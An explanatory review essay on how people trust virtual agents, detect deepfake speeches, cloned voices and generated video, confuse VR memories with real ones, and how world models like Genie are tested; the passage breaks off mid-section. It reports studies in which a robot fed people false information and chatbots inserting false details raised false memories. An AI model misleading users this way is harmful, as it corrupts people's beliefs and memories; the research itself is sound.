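Researchers often ask people about trust because this is easier than measuring their behaviour. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley, the idea that people find almost-human figures eerie. Most of the studies used still images or hypothetical scenarios with little live interaction, and most measured trust by asking participants for their opinions.

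A familiar face and voice can shift these opinions. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes an experiment in which people in VR met an agent that looked and sounded like a professor they knew, and another with a generic appearance. Both agents had the same knowledge of game development, but people rated the familiar one as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likable. An impostor might exploit that trust, but participants only rated the agents, so we don't know whether they would have accepted a false claim from the familiar agent that they would have rejected from the generic one.

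Higher trust doesn't always change what people do. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in agents that looked more human, but how much they relied on the advice depended on its quality. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donations did not differ between people advised by an AI, people advised by a human and people given no advice. Sun and Botev's headset group felt significantly more rapport with the virtual robot than the laptop group did, but the two groups delegated about equally often.

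Trust still seems to matter. In both drone experiments, participants who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to give in to it, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a text chatbot more did worse when its answers were wrong. A physical body may change trust too little to produce a detectable change in behaviour. In the first drone experiment, people rated the physical robot 0.23 points more intelligent than the projection on a five-point scale. Based on the link between those ratings and reversals, that difference would raise reversals by only four or five percentage points, less than the experiment could reliably detect.

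People can also follow advice without believing it. In the first drone experiment, participants who gave in to the robot were no more confident in their new answer than in their old one (about 48 out of 100 for both). A trust questionnaire or a test of whether they had noticed a possible error could miss these people. They already had doubts when they changed their answer, so a warning that the robot might be wrong would have told them little new.

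## Fabricated speeches judged from text, sound and video

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, found that fabricated speeches were harder to pass off as real on video than in a transcript. This is evidence against the idea that richer presentation makes people less critical. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,215 participants, measuring how well people distinguished real speeches from fabricated ones. Everyone used an ordinary screen, so the experiments didn't test headsets.

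### One speech, several forms

The first experiment used 32 short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, averaging 21 seconds. Half were real. For the other half, the researchers wrote scripts, had voice actors read them, and used a lip-syncing algorithm to make the mouth in real footage match the new words. Any speech could appear as a transcript, audio, silent video or video with sound, and the last three sometimes had subtitles.

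In Experiment 1a, 501 people judged these speeches. They knew that half were fabricated and were told after each one whether it was real. Experiment 1b was the same test, taken by 41,313 people who found the website on their own. It was not preregistered. Experiment 3 had 1,006 participants, better fakes and no feedback.

| Form of the speech | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
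| Transcript | 57% correct | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

(The silent videos had subtitles in Experiment 3 but not in the 1a figure. The 1b figure combines both kinds.)

Accuracy rose with each added channel in all three experiments. People got better at recognizing both real and fabricated speeches, which signal detection theory calls an improvement in sensitivity. In Experiment 3, video with sound raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on real speeches and 27 points on fabricated ones, compared with transcripts. Greater readiness to believe cannot explain this alone, because it would have led people to accept more fabricated speeches as well as more real ones.

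Better fakes reduced the advantage. In Experiment 2, 302 people watched videos with sound, including fakes with retouched faces and added background noise. They caught 83% of the fakes voiced by an actor, but only 72% of those with synthetic voices. Participants in Experiment 1a had caught 87% of the fakes shown as full video. Experiment 3 used the synthetic voices throughout, which probably explains much of the fall in accuracy for audio, from 81% to 65%. The lack of feedback may also explain some of it.

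### When nobody mentioned fakes

Participants who have to answer "real or fake?" are already suspicious. So in Experiment 5, Groh and colleagues showed 200 people ten speeches each and asked only what came to mind. Three of the researchers then marked the answers that expressed suspicion that a speech was fabricated.

| Form of the speech | Fabricated speeches suspected | Real speeches suspected |
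| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6.0% |

Participants were again best at telling fabricated speeches from real ones on video, with a d′ of about 1.1, compared with about 0.2 for both audio and transcripts. But about two thirds of the fabricated videos drew no suspicious comment, and synthetic audio raised hardly more suspicion than transcripts.

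The setting was more favourable to detection than a social media feed. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each speech and write at least 50 characters about it. Some had also just watched an obviously manipulated clip, in which a man's face and glasses change shape, which made them more suspicious of real speeches. The figures for transcripts are the least certain, because the three researchers agreed least about those answers. When someone doubts a politician's quotation, it can be hard to tell whether they doubt that the politician said it or that it is true.

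### Why a transcript gives so little away

A transcript contains no evidence of whether a politician actually spoke the words, so readers can only judge whether they sound like something the politician would say. Groh and colleagues deliberately made this a poor guide by including speeches that matched the politicians' known views and speeches that didn't, so some real speeches sounded out of character. Readers might do better when a forger gets the politician's views wrong.

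A forged video has to get much more right than a forged transcript. The voice needs the speaker's tone and rhythm, and the lips have to move in time with it. People know both presidents well enough to notice mistakes in any of these. The video group had more evidence than the transcript group, and may not have been trying any harder.

Experiment 4 avoided visual flaws by using genuine footage. The researchers took 16 real speeches and made a second version of each, in which an actor spoke the president's words. They played both versions to 206 people, either as audio alone or over the footage, and asked whose voice it was.

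| | Actor's voice recognised as an actor's | President's voice mistaken for an actor's | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio | 85% | 24% | 1.7 | −0.17 |
| Audio with genuine footage | 75% | 16% | 1.7 | 0.17 |

(The d′ and c values are calculated from the average rates.)

The footage barely changed people's sensitivity, meaning how well they told real voices from fake ones. But it shifted their criterion, making them more willing to accept whatever they heard as authentic. The realism heuristic predicts this pattern. In the other experiments, the flaws in the forged faces were apparently informative enough to outweigh this greater willingness to believe.

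These results concern whether a recording is authentic, not whether a statement is true. Visitors who notice that a virtual guide's voice is synthetic still can't tell whether the demolished town hall had a gallery. They also don't know how the guide should sound, as they might with a famous person. The results therefore apply best to impersonations of famous people made with tools from 2023 or earlier.

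### Video from current models

Those tools mostly altered a face in existing footage, whereas newer models generate the whole scene. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on five-second clips of one person speaking, with fakes made by seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026. People caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips, a d′ of about 0.8. On two collections of older-style deepfakes, they caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes and did about equally well on the real clips, for a d′ of 1.2 to 1.4.

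People find it hard to spot AI-generated clips of everyday scenes too. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans clips of ordinary health, environmental and entertainment scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.66 and almost no bias towards answering "human-made" or "AI-made". Their overall expectations were fairly realistic, as they had predicted an average score of 62%. But those who were too certain of individual judgments were more inclined to call clips human-made and more willing to share them.

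How often people catch a fake clip depends heavily on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people caught 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a text prompt. They recognised 64% of the real clips as real, so they could barely tell text-to-video clips from real ones (d′ of about 0.2). However, the study used only six clips of each AI type, and the animated clips came from a different model from the text-to-video ones. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found a similar spread among generators. Its 20 reviewers, who could also answer "uncertain", labelled 60.3% of the fake crisis videos as generated, but only 40.7% of those from the model Seedance 2.0.

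Shykula and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Sarfraz and colleagues all removed the sound from their videos, so their results don't show that the advantage of video has disappeared. Overall accuracy was low in all three studies, at between 60% and 64%, but it was also low for the silent presidential speeches, at 64%. The material is too different for a close comparison, and none of the three studies shows how well people would judge a current fake that has both a voice and a face.

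### Voices

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online listening game with 1,768 people and 138 speech systems. Listeners caught 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in 2021, but recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis but have become more sceptical of all speech.

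Greater scepticism alone doesn't quite fit the numbers, because it would also have led listeners to catch more fakes. At the 2021 level of sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.2), listeners who rejected 36% of real recordings should have caught about 80% of the fakes. They caught 71%, and d′ fell to about 0.9. Listeners seem to have become more suspicious, but they also became worse at telling real recordings from fakes. Some of the decline may be because the two studies used different recordings.

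The average also includes many older systems. Listeners caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which a fraudster could most easily use. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, similarly found that people recognised a voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time. When asked whether a clone and a real recording belonged to the same person, people said yes about 80% of the time.

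Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones in excerpts from simulated scam calls. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current systems can imitate. Relying on these cues can lead listeners to mistake a hesitant machine for a person, or a fluent person for a machine.

Training has helped little. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found that hearing five examples of synthetic speech beforehand improved detection only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices without improving their answers. People did better when Mai and colleagues played them a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence, picking out the fake 86% of the time. But the victim of a fake call rarely has the real version to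 compare.

### Distraction and combined cues

One reason a headset might reduce scrutiny is that the scene takes up attention. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild version of this. Thirty people judged whether they were hearing real newsreaders or voice clones while doing a simple memory task that involved comparing each item with the one before it. The task did not generally reduce their accuracy.

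In a second experiment, participants watched news footage related to the story while they listened, and they became significantly better at detecting the clones. This is puzzling, because the newsreader was not visible and the footage contained no evidence about the voice. The result also differs from Groh's Experiment 4, where genuine footage of the speaker left accuracy unchanged. The experiment had 30 participants, so I would wait for a replication before relying on this result. The memory task was also far lighter than a task like furnishing a virtual city by voice command, so the study provides little evidence about demanding immersive work.

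If video helps because it offers more signs of forgery, people who use more of those signs should do better. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) had 195 young adults each judge four videos of public figures and report which visual, audio and knowledge cues they had used. Participants recognised 79% of the real videos and caught 72% of the deepfakes. Combining different kinds of cues was associated with higher accuracy on real videos but had no significant association with accuracy on deepfakes.

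That is weak evidence against combining cues, because people used all three kinds in about 80% of their judgments of deepfakes, leaving few cases for comparison. Which cue they relied on may matter more. Accuracy on deepfakes was 84% when people relied on the speaker's appearance, such as irregularities in the face, and 48% when they relied on production quality. The direction of cause is unclear here too, since someone who notices a warped mouth will naturally report having looked at the face.

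### False stories that were more believable as video

Unlike Groh and colleagues, Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021) found in *Seeing Is Believing* that people were more likely to believe false stories in video than in audio or text. They showed 180 people in India one of three false stories as a WhatsApp message, in text, audio or video. On a seven-point scale, average credibility was 4.58 for video, 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text. When asked directly, 58% of the video group thought the story was real, compared with 48% for audio and 33% for text.

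People who cared little about a story's subject found video the most credible format, while those who cared a lot found text and audio more credible than video. All the stories were false, so the experiment can't show whether video would have raised belief in true stories just as much.

A third experiment found no difference between the three formats. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, placed an invented scandal about the US senator Elizabeth Warren in a simulated news feed. Washington University in St. Louis reports in *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* that the survey had 5,724 respondents, and that the scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as video, 44% of those who heard it and 42% of those who read it.

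These results may be compatible, because they involve different kinds of fakes. One of the Indian videos showed a man whom villagers had caught with weapons taped to his body. The villagers called him a terrorist, but he was apparently planning to attack a former girlfriend. Only the explanation was false, so a viewer could check every frame for signs of forgery and still believe the story. Another video supposedly showed a factory making rice from plastic, and one participant believed it "because I saw the plastic rice being made in front of me".

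Pictures can thus encourage belief while also exposing a forgery, and which effect is larger depends on the fake. Video helped people detect the presidential deepfakes because the faces and voices had flaws, while the wording offered few clues. In the Indian story about the armed man, the pictures encouraged belief and there was no forged face to expose it, much like the genuine footage in Experiment 4.

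In the Warren experiment, people may have judged mainly by the scandal itself, which was the same in every format. A later task in the same survey supports this. When respondents tried to pick out deepfakes among eight news clips, 89% correctly identified a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% identified one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax. Party loyalty also mattered, as half of the Republicans believed a genuine and embarrassing recording of Barack Obama, compared with 20% of the Democrats.

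This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the experiments also differed in country, year and the question participants were asked. Other comparisons don't settle it. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake scandal videos damaged politicians' reputations but text-only fakes did not. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment with 443 people in which amateur deepfakes were not consistently more effective than the same stories as text. About three quarters of the participants identified the fakes when asked, but a third also rejected a true story. Both studies measured political attitudes, which can change independently of belief. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 studies, many of which had no comparison with text or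 any other ordinary form of misinformation.

If the explanation is right, the advantage of video should shrink as forgeries improve, because their flaws will disappear but video will still encourage people to believe what they see. Repeating Experiment 3 with current tools and the sound on would test this. Viewers should then be no better than readers at telling real speeches from fabricated ones, and should accept more of both as real. Adding a set of genuine recordings, half of them containing a factual error, would show whether seeing and hearing a real speaker also makes people less likely to notice the speaker's errors.

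## Virtual events remembered as real

People who miss an error at first sometimes get a chance to correct it later. Suppose a visitor leaves the virtual town hall believing that the real hall had a gallery, and reads a month later that the designers invented parts of the building. The correction helps only if the visitor remembers that the gallery came from the headset, because otherwise they have no reason to apply the correction to it.

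Source monitoring is working out where a memory came from. Rubo, Messerli and Munsch (2021), in *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality*, explain that a memory can carry a "source tag", such as the magazine in which someone read a fact. If the tag is vague or missing, people infer the source from qualities of the memory, including its sensory detail and how easily it comes to mind. A real swim in the sea usually leaves a richer memory than a story about one. VR could make this inference less reliable, because people who climb a virtual staircase also remember climbing and looking around.

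VR users are well aware while in the headset that the situation is artificial, but the distinction between virtual and real may blur in hindsight, according to the University of Fribourg's (2021) summary of a study by its researchers Rubo and colleagues.

### The film set behind the moon

In Brown and colleagues' moon-landing example, each teacher was in their own office, and walking around it moved their avatar across the moonscape. When they reached out, they saw their virtual hands touch the lander. After discovering the film set, they could walk into the warehouse and look back at the lander through its windows.

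Brown and colleagues distinguish a mis-experience, an encounter with false content in VR, from a misperception, the false belief that may result. They don't report that any of the teachers began to doubt the moon landing, so the example shows a mis-experience without a misperception. They worry that because none of the teachers had walked on the real moon, the closest thing they had to a memory of it came from a scene that presented the landing as fake.

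Virtual experiences could also interfere with memories of real ones. Brown and colleagues connect this to the misinformation effect, a term the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus uses for the damage misleading information does to memories of earlier events. A virtual copy of someone's old school, for example, might change what they remember about the real building.

Brown and colleagues don't treat VR as a single medium because headsets vary so much. A cardboard viewer may track only the rotation of the head, while an expensive headset also follows the user's movements and fills more of the view. Brown and colleagues therefore predict separately how each feature could contribute to false beliefs. They divide the features into immersive ones, such as head tracking and stereoscopic vision (a separate image for each eye, which gives a sense of depth), and content features, such as giving users a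 virtual body or keeping the world consistent and persistent. In the moon scene, head tracking let the teachers discover the warehouse by turning round, and their virtual bodies let them touch the lander.

These were untested predictions, but Brown and colleagues could cite a few studies in which people later remembered virtual simulations as real.

In a 2009 study, Segovia and Bailenson randomly assigned 55 preschool and elementary-school children to sit idle, imagine an event, watch a virtual child take part in it, or watch a virtual version of themselves do so. They questioned the children beforehand, immediately afterwards and some days later. Among the elementary-school children, watching a virtual self led to more false memories than sitting idle, but so did imagining the event. The preschoolers were about equally likely to form false memories in all four groups. Children can evidently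 come to remember a virtual event as real, but the study is weak evidence that VR is especially good at causing this.

### Plastic animals on a table

Rubo and colleagues tested source memory in 19 adults, most of them women in their early twenties. The Covid-19 pandemic ended the study before it reached its planned sample size. Participants sat at a table and looked at 30 animal figurines for five seconds each. They saw some as physical models, some as 3D copies in a VR headset and some as 3D copies on a monitor. The virtual table and room resembled the real ones.

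Each participant did six rounds, each using only two of the three formats. Participants knew they would have to remember which format each animal had appeared in. Immediately after each round, they saw pictures of the animals and chose between the two formats, so guessing would have produced errors half the time.

Participants confused VR with reality in 16.6% of their answers and the monitor with reality in 10.8%, a significant difference (p = 0.03). They confused VR with the monitor most often, in 25.6% of answers. By this measure, VR resembled reality more than the monitor did, but it still resembled the monitor more than it resembled reality.

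The errors also went in both directions at similar rates:

| Formats in the round | Artificial object remembered as real | Real object remembered as artificial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VR and reality | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Monitor and reality | 11.1% | 10.5% |

These averages give a d′ of about 1.9 for telling VR from reality and 2.5 for telling the monitor from reality, with almost no bias towards either answer. Participants therefore found VR harder than the monitor to tell from reality, but they weren't generally inclined to remember virtual things as real. Someone who loses track of the source could just as easily dismiss something real as virtual.

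When participants were highly confident, they made the most errors about animals they had seen in VR. This matters for correcting mistakes because a person who feels sure a memory is real has little reason to check it.

The experiment also tested whether interaction, one of the features that might cause confusion, affected participants' errors. In some rounds, they could pick up the real animals, move the virtual ones with a controller or rotate those on the monitor with a keyboard. This made no detectable difference, although 19 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

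The task removed many of the clues that people would have outside a laboratory. The same 30 animals appeared in every format and in every round, so a participant had to remember whether the cow was virtual *this time*. Someone who remembers visiting a virtual town hall can work out that the visit was virtual because the building no longer exists. But participants knew what they had to remember and answered within minutes, which should have made the task easier than remembering a source a month later.

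*Was it real or virtual* (2024) confirmed in a study of 29 people that source confusion still occurs with more recent VR technology. Participants distinguished virtual memories from real ones using flaws such as poor rendering and their assumptions about what VR can do. Better graphics could therefore make the two harder to tell apart, just as a fabricated speech is harder to detect when the forgery has fewer flaws.

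### An argument in a lecture hall

For *Virtual Reality Provides an Eyewitness Experience That Is Similar to Real Life*, Green, Clark and colleagues (2025) staged a disruption during a psychology lecture at the University of Bedfordshire. Two actors came in, argued with the lecturer about their grades for about two minutes, and pushed things onto the floor as they left. The students were meant to think it was real. A hidden 360-degree camera recorded the scene, and the researchers later showed the recording to other people on a monitor or in a headset. The live, monitor and headset groups had 47 people each.

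| | Monitor | VR | Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sense of being there (1 to 5) | 2.23 | 3.04 | 3.23 |
| Realism (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.82 | 4.28 |
| Negative emotion score | 15.7 | 14.8 | 18.8 |
| Details reported in free recall | 34.5 | 33.3 | 22.5 |
| Accuracy of free recall | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Accuracy on specific questions | 63% | 59% | 68% |

The VR group felt almost as present as the people who had been in the room, and the difference was not significant. But the live group rated the scene as significantly more realistic and felt significantly worse during it. VR seems to have reproduced the sense of being in the lecture hall better than the belief that two people were really shouting at the lecturer. Heart rates rose slightly among people wearing the headset but not among those watching on a monitor. The researchers could not measure heart rates in the live group.

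Green and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. This is convincing for free recall, where the averages were almost identical, but less so for the specific questions, where the live group did nine percentage points better than the VR group. A simple comparison of those two groups would give a p-value of about 0.01, although the researchers' overall test, which covered all three groups and several measures, was not significant (p = 0.08).

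The live group was also not randomly assigned. Its members were third-year students who had come for a lecture and then answered on paper, while the others had volunteered for a memory study and answered on a computer. These differences may be why the live group wrote down fewer details.

The study measured how much people remembered and how the event felt, but not whether they could identify the source of a memory. The VR group had just put on a headset in a laboratory, so they would presumably have known that they hadn't been at the lecture. The results therefore show that a VR recording can feel much like attending an event, but not that people later believe they attended it.

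### Headset and screen in brain recordings

Psychologists distinguish familiarity, a vague sense of having encountered something before, from recollection, which involves remembering the circumstances. A person with only familiarity might recognise the gallery in a photograph of the reconstruction without remembering that they saw it through a headset.

In *Engrams Formed in Virtual Reality Exhibit Reduced Familiarity Upon Retrieval*, Kisker, Soethe and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people 100 everyday objects in a headset and 100 on a large screen, and asked them to judge whether each would be bigger than a shoebox in real life. The participants didn't know a memory test would follow. The researchers then recorded the participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes while they looked at pictures of all 200 objects and 100 new ones.

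People recognised about 75% of the objects they had seen before on either device. When they recognised one, they chose the right device about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many participants therefore remembered an object they had seen recently but had little idea whether they had seen it in the headset. In Rubo's experiment, people telling VR from a monitor were right about 74% of the time, perhaps because they knew they would need to remember. They also had fewer objects to remember and longer to look at each one.

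In the brain recordings, a signal associated with retrieving the context of a memory suggested more recollection and less familiarity for objects seen in the headset. If people recollected more about those objects, one might expect them to identify the device more often, but they didn't.

A follow-up did not reproduce the difference. In Kisker, Sagehorn and Gruber (2026), *Electrophysiological correlates of contextual retrieval following virtual reality and desktop-based encoding*, another 31 people judged either the size of each object or its position on a virtual table. They recognised only about 51% of the old objects, and correctly identified the device 55.8% of the time for the headset and 53.9% for the screen. The signal that differed in 2025 no longer showed a significant difference in recollection or familiarity. The task was harder and left fewer usable recordings, so a small difference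 could have gone undetected.

Participants were better at remembering what they had done with an object than which device had displayed it. They correctly identified the task for 79.9% of the objects whose size they had judged and 54.5% of those whose position they had judged. Some of that gap could come from participants answering "size" when unsure. A user who concentrates on a task in a headset may later remember the task but not that they did it in a headset.

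The follow-up's results on confidence are also less worrying than those of Rubo's experiment. When an object came from the headset, people were more confident if they identified the device correctly than if they got it wrong. Their confidence did not differ significantly for objects from the screen.

Neither experiment included real objects, so neither can show whether people confuse VR with reality. Kisker and colleagues describe a comparison by Johnsdorf and colleagues that did include them. Objects seen on a desktop screen produced a significant brain signal associated with familiarity, while objects seen in VR or real life did not. This suggests that VR memories resemble real ones more closely than screen memories do. But people can tell two memories apart even if they produce similar signals, as with memories of two real holidays.

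Both of Kisker's experiments also bear on Brown's feature-by-feature account. The headset and screen showed the same objects in the same virtual setting. The main difference was whether the objects appeared in three dimensions, and depth alone did not make the objects more memorable. VR has improved memory in some other experiments, but those often gave people richer scenes or let them explore.

### Photographs that AI had edited

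AI can distort memories without a headset. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people in the United States 24 photographs over two minutes. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set. One group saw the same photographs again, and another saw versions in which AI had altered 12 of them, for instance by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. Two more groups saw five-second AI-generated videos made from the original or edited photographs. Participants then answered questions about the first set and could choose "unsure".

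| Second set | False memories (out of 12) | Correct memories (out of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 2.27 | 7.94 |
| Videos of original photographs | 2.84 | 6.98 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 6.47 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.26 |

Edited photographs produced significantly more false memories than the originals did, and videos of edited photographs produced about twice as many as the originals. People who saw these videos were also about 19% more confident in their false memories than the control group.

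The effect of movement is less clear. Turning the edited photographs into videos significantly reduced the number of correct memories, but the paper doesn't report a significant increase in false ones. Videos of the original photographs produced slightly more false memories than the photographs themselves, but the difference wasn't significant.

Many of these false memories could be errors of source. Someone who says that the original photograph included a military vehicle may accurately remember seeing the vehicle but have seen it only in the edited version. To correct the error, they need to remember which picture it was in.

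The second set was labeled as AI-enhanced, and the instructions described it as a filtered version of the first. Participants still made these errors, so the label did not fully protect them. Because every group saw a label, the experiment can't show whether the label helped.

There was no text or VR group, so these results don't show that immersion makes false memories more likely. Words can also produce false memories. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, in which researchers implanted false memories of getting lost as a child in 25% of participants. A larger replication found 35%. They also describe an experiment in which a social robot gave people incorrect information before a memory test. Participants adopted 77% of the false words, and the robot influenced them about as much as a human did. MIT Media Lab's *AI-Implanted False Memories* lists another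 study by the group. According to that study's title, false information subtly inserted into chatbot conversations increased false memories.

### Confusion outside the laboratory

These experiments don't show that adults mistake virtual events for real ones in ordinary use. Rubo's participants confused virtual and real figurines after the researchers had made the two look alike, and people who watched the lecture-hall argument in VR never had to say whether they had been there. Adults can also reason about what must have happened, so someone who has visited the moon in a headset will not conclude years later that they really went there, even if the memory is vivid.

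That reasoning is less useful when the virtual event could easily have been real. Rubo and colleagues imagine an architect who spends so much time in virtual building sites that they lose track of which ones they have visited in person. An employee who has meetings in a virtual copy of their office might forget whether a colleague agreed to something there or in the real office. They might also remember a fire exit that exists only in the copy, which could be dangerous.

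AR may make people more likely to remember virtual events as real, because it shows virtual objects in the same room as real ones. In *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion*, Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic (2025) propose a way to test whether visually marking virtual objects would help people remember which objects were virtual and which were real.

Someone could also cause the confusion deliberately. *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* (Bonnail, Lecolinet and colleagues, 2023) gives a framework for how VR and AR could alter memories while people form them, before they recall them, or as they recall them. It does not measure how well these manipulations work.

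Some evidence also suggests that VR acts as a separate setting for memory. *Changing between virtual reality and real-world adversely affects memory recall accuracy* found that people recalled items less accurately after moving between VR and the real world, but not when they memorised and recalled the items in VR. A visitor who takes off the headset might therefore remember fewer details of the town hall, both true and false, and have less to compare with a floor plan.

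Perhaps the most likely failure is that visitors will remember the gallery but forget that they saw it in a headset. Readers can forget their sources in the same way, and none of these experiments compares how well corrections work after VR and after text. To test this, researchers could show one group the town hall in a headset and give another a written description with the same false features. A week later, they would tell everyone that the material had contained errors, without saying which, and ask what the building was like and where each belief came from. If visitors still said there was a gallery because they had forgotten the headset, their source monitoring would have failed, while those who remembered the headset and still believed in the gallery would need better evidence about the building.

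## AI-generated worlds and how they are tested before release

People designed the moonscape with the film crew behind it and the train ride from Zurich to Geneva, and chose what visitors would find there. A world model can generate a place from a short description without anyone choosing most of what is in it. Developers can't inspect the whole place before release because most of it doesn't exist until a user explores it.

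### How a model generates a place to explore

In a video game or an architect's VR model, the computer stores the shape and position of each object. When the user turns, the software calculates how the objects look from the new angle. A staircase stays where the designer put it, and a ball rolls according to rules a programmer wrote.

Genie, a line of world models from Google DeepMind, instead generates a world one frame at a time. The user supplies a description or a picture, and the model generates a first view. When the user moves forward, the model predicts the next frame from the description, the earlier frames and that movement. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* describes this process for the previous version, Genie 3, which generated 20 to 24 frames a second. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a member of the team explains that the model simulates effects such as spilled water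 "with no game engine running in the background".

The model has learned how scenes usually change after an action, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview with two of Genie's developers. If the user bumps into a ball, it will probably roll, because balls usually do. But no rule keeps the ball's weight constant or prevents the room's door from disappearing.

A generated world's consistency depends on how much of its history the model can use. Willison (2024) describes an extreme failure in Oasis, a generated imitation of the game Minecraft. Whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost the player's location and generated a new world. Genie 3 does much better. Google DeepMind reports that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model can recall specific changes for up to a minute, but that inaccuracies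 tend to grow the longer a world runs.

If someone asks such a model for the demolished town hall, it might add a public gallery because many council chambers have one. There would be no designer to ask about the gallery and possibly no floor plan, even a wrong one. Automatic checks could have caught most of the misplaced buildings in Chen and Kristensson's virtual city, but they would not work here because they need a list of objects and coordinates.

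### Genie 4

In January 2026, Google announced that AI Ultra subscribers in the United States could try Genie 3 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). Noema magazine published an essay by Ben Bariach on synthetic worlds the same month. Google introduced the current version, Genie 4, on October 27 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026) and opened it to eligible subscribers on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Developers could build on it a day later, with 720p video and sound (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

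Users can type instructions while they explore, for example to change the weather or add a character, and the characters can talk to them. In *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind promises "plausible cause-and-effect sequences". One of the sample prompts has a robot arm drop liquid into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". The person who wrote that prompt knows the sparks appear because the prompt asked for them, but a student who found the same laboratory in a lesson might conclude that the liquid caused them.

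Genie 4's listed limitations include objects that shift or drift, unreliable sound, and text that is often legible only if it was in the user's description. Continuous interaction lasts about a minute, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3. Google DeepMind also warns that Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. This limitation may be the most likely to create false beliefs, because the developers have been connecting Genie to real places. Google announced in 2026 that Genie would be able to use locations from Street View, its collection of street photographs, and it has suggested that students could use Genie 3 to explore ancient Rome.

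Building a generated world from real material can make its invented parts more believable. In Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026), a writer gave Genie 3 a photograph of migrant workers that Dorothea Lange took in the 1930s, and was soon walking around inside it. The model had invented everything beyond the photograph's edges, including scenery behind the camera in the same dusty style. A visitor who recognised the photograph might reasonably assume that the rest came from the archive too.

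Google DeepMind ran internal evaluations aimed at preventing "harmful or malicious content" and gave Genie 4 to trusted testers before wider release. It also adds SynthID, a watermark that people can't perceive but software can detect, to all of the model's video and sound. The watermark identifies where a scene came from but doesn't show whether the scene is accurate.

### The fruit that the robot missed

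Errors in a generated world are hard to count when nobody knows what should have happened in it. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing generated videos with recordings of real events. The recordings show a robot or a human hand attempting simple tasks: picking up fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling a drawer. A world model is given the first image and the exact sequence of movements, and has to predict the rest of the video. The benchmark measures how accurate the models are, but not how many of their errors people catch.

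In one example, a robot's gripper closes and misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video of the same movement shows the gripper picking it up. Each frame could have come from a successful attempt, so viewers see nothing odd, such as a floating cup, that would reveal the error. To catch it, they would need to see the real recording or know that the grip was too loose.

Models were generally much better at showing the robot's movements than at showing their effects. One measure compares where things appear in the generated video and in the recording, on a scale from 0 to 100. Over the first 30 seconds on one robot, the AgiBot G2, the model Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. These are similarity scores, so 45.4 doesn't mean that the object was in the right place 45.4% of the time. Duan and colleagues found the same gap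 for every model they tested, on both robots and on human hands. This is probably partly because the model receives the arm's movements as input but must predict what happens to the object.

The table gives results for the same robot. An AI judge scored each attempt by checking whether its final image matched statements about the real result, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper".

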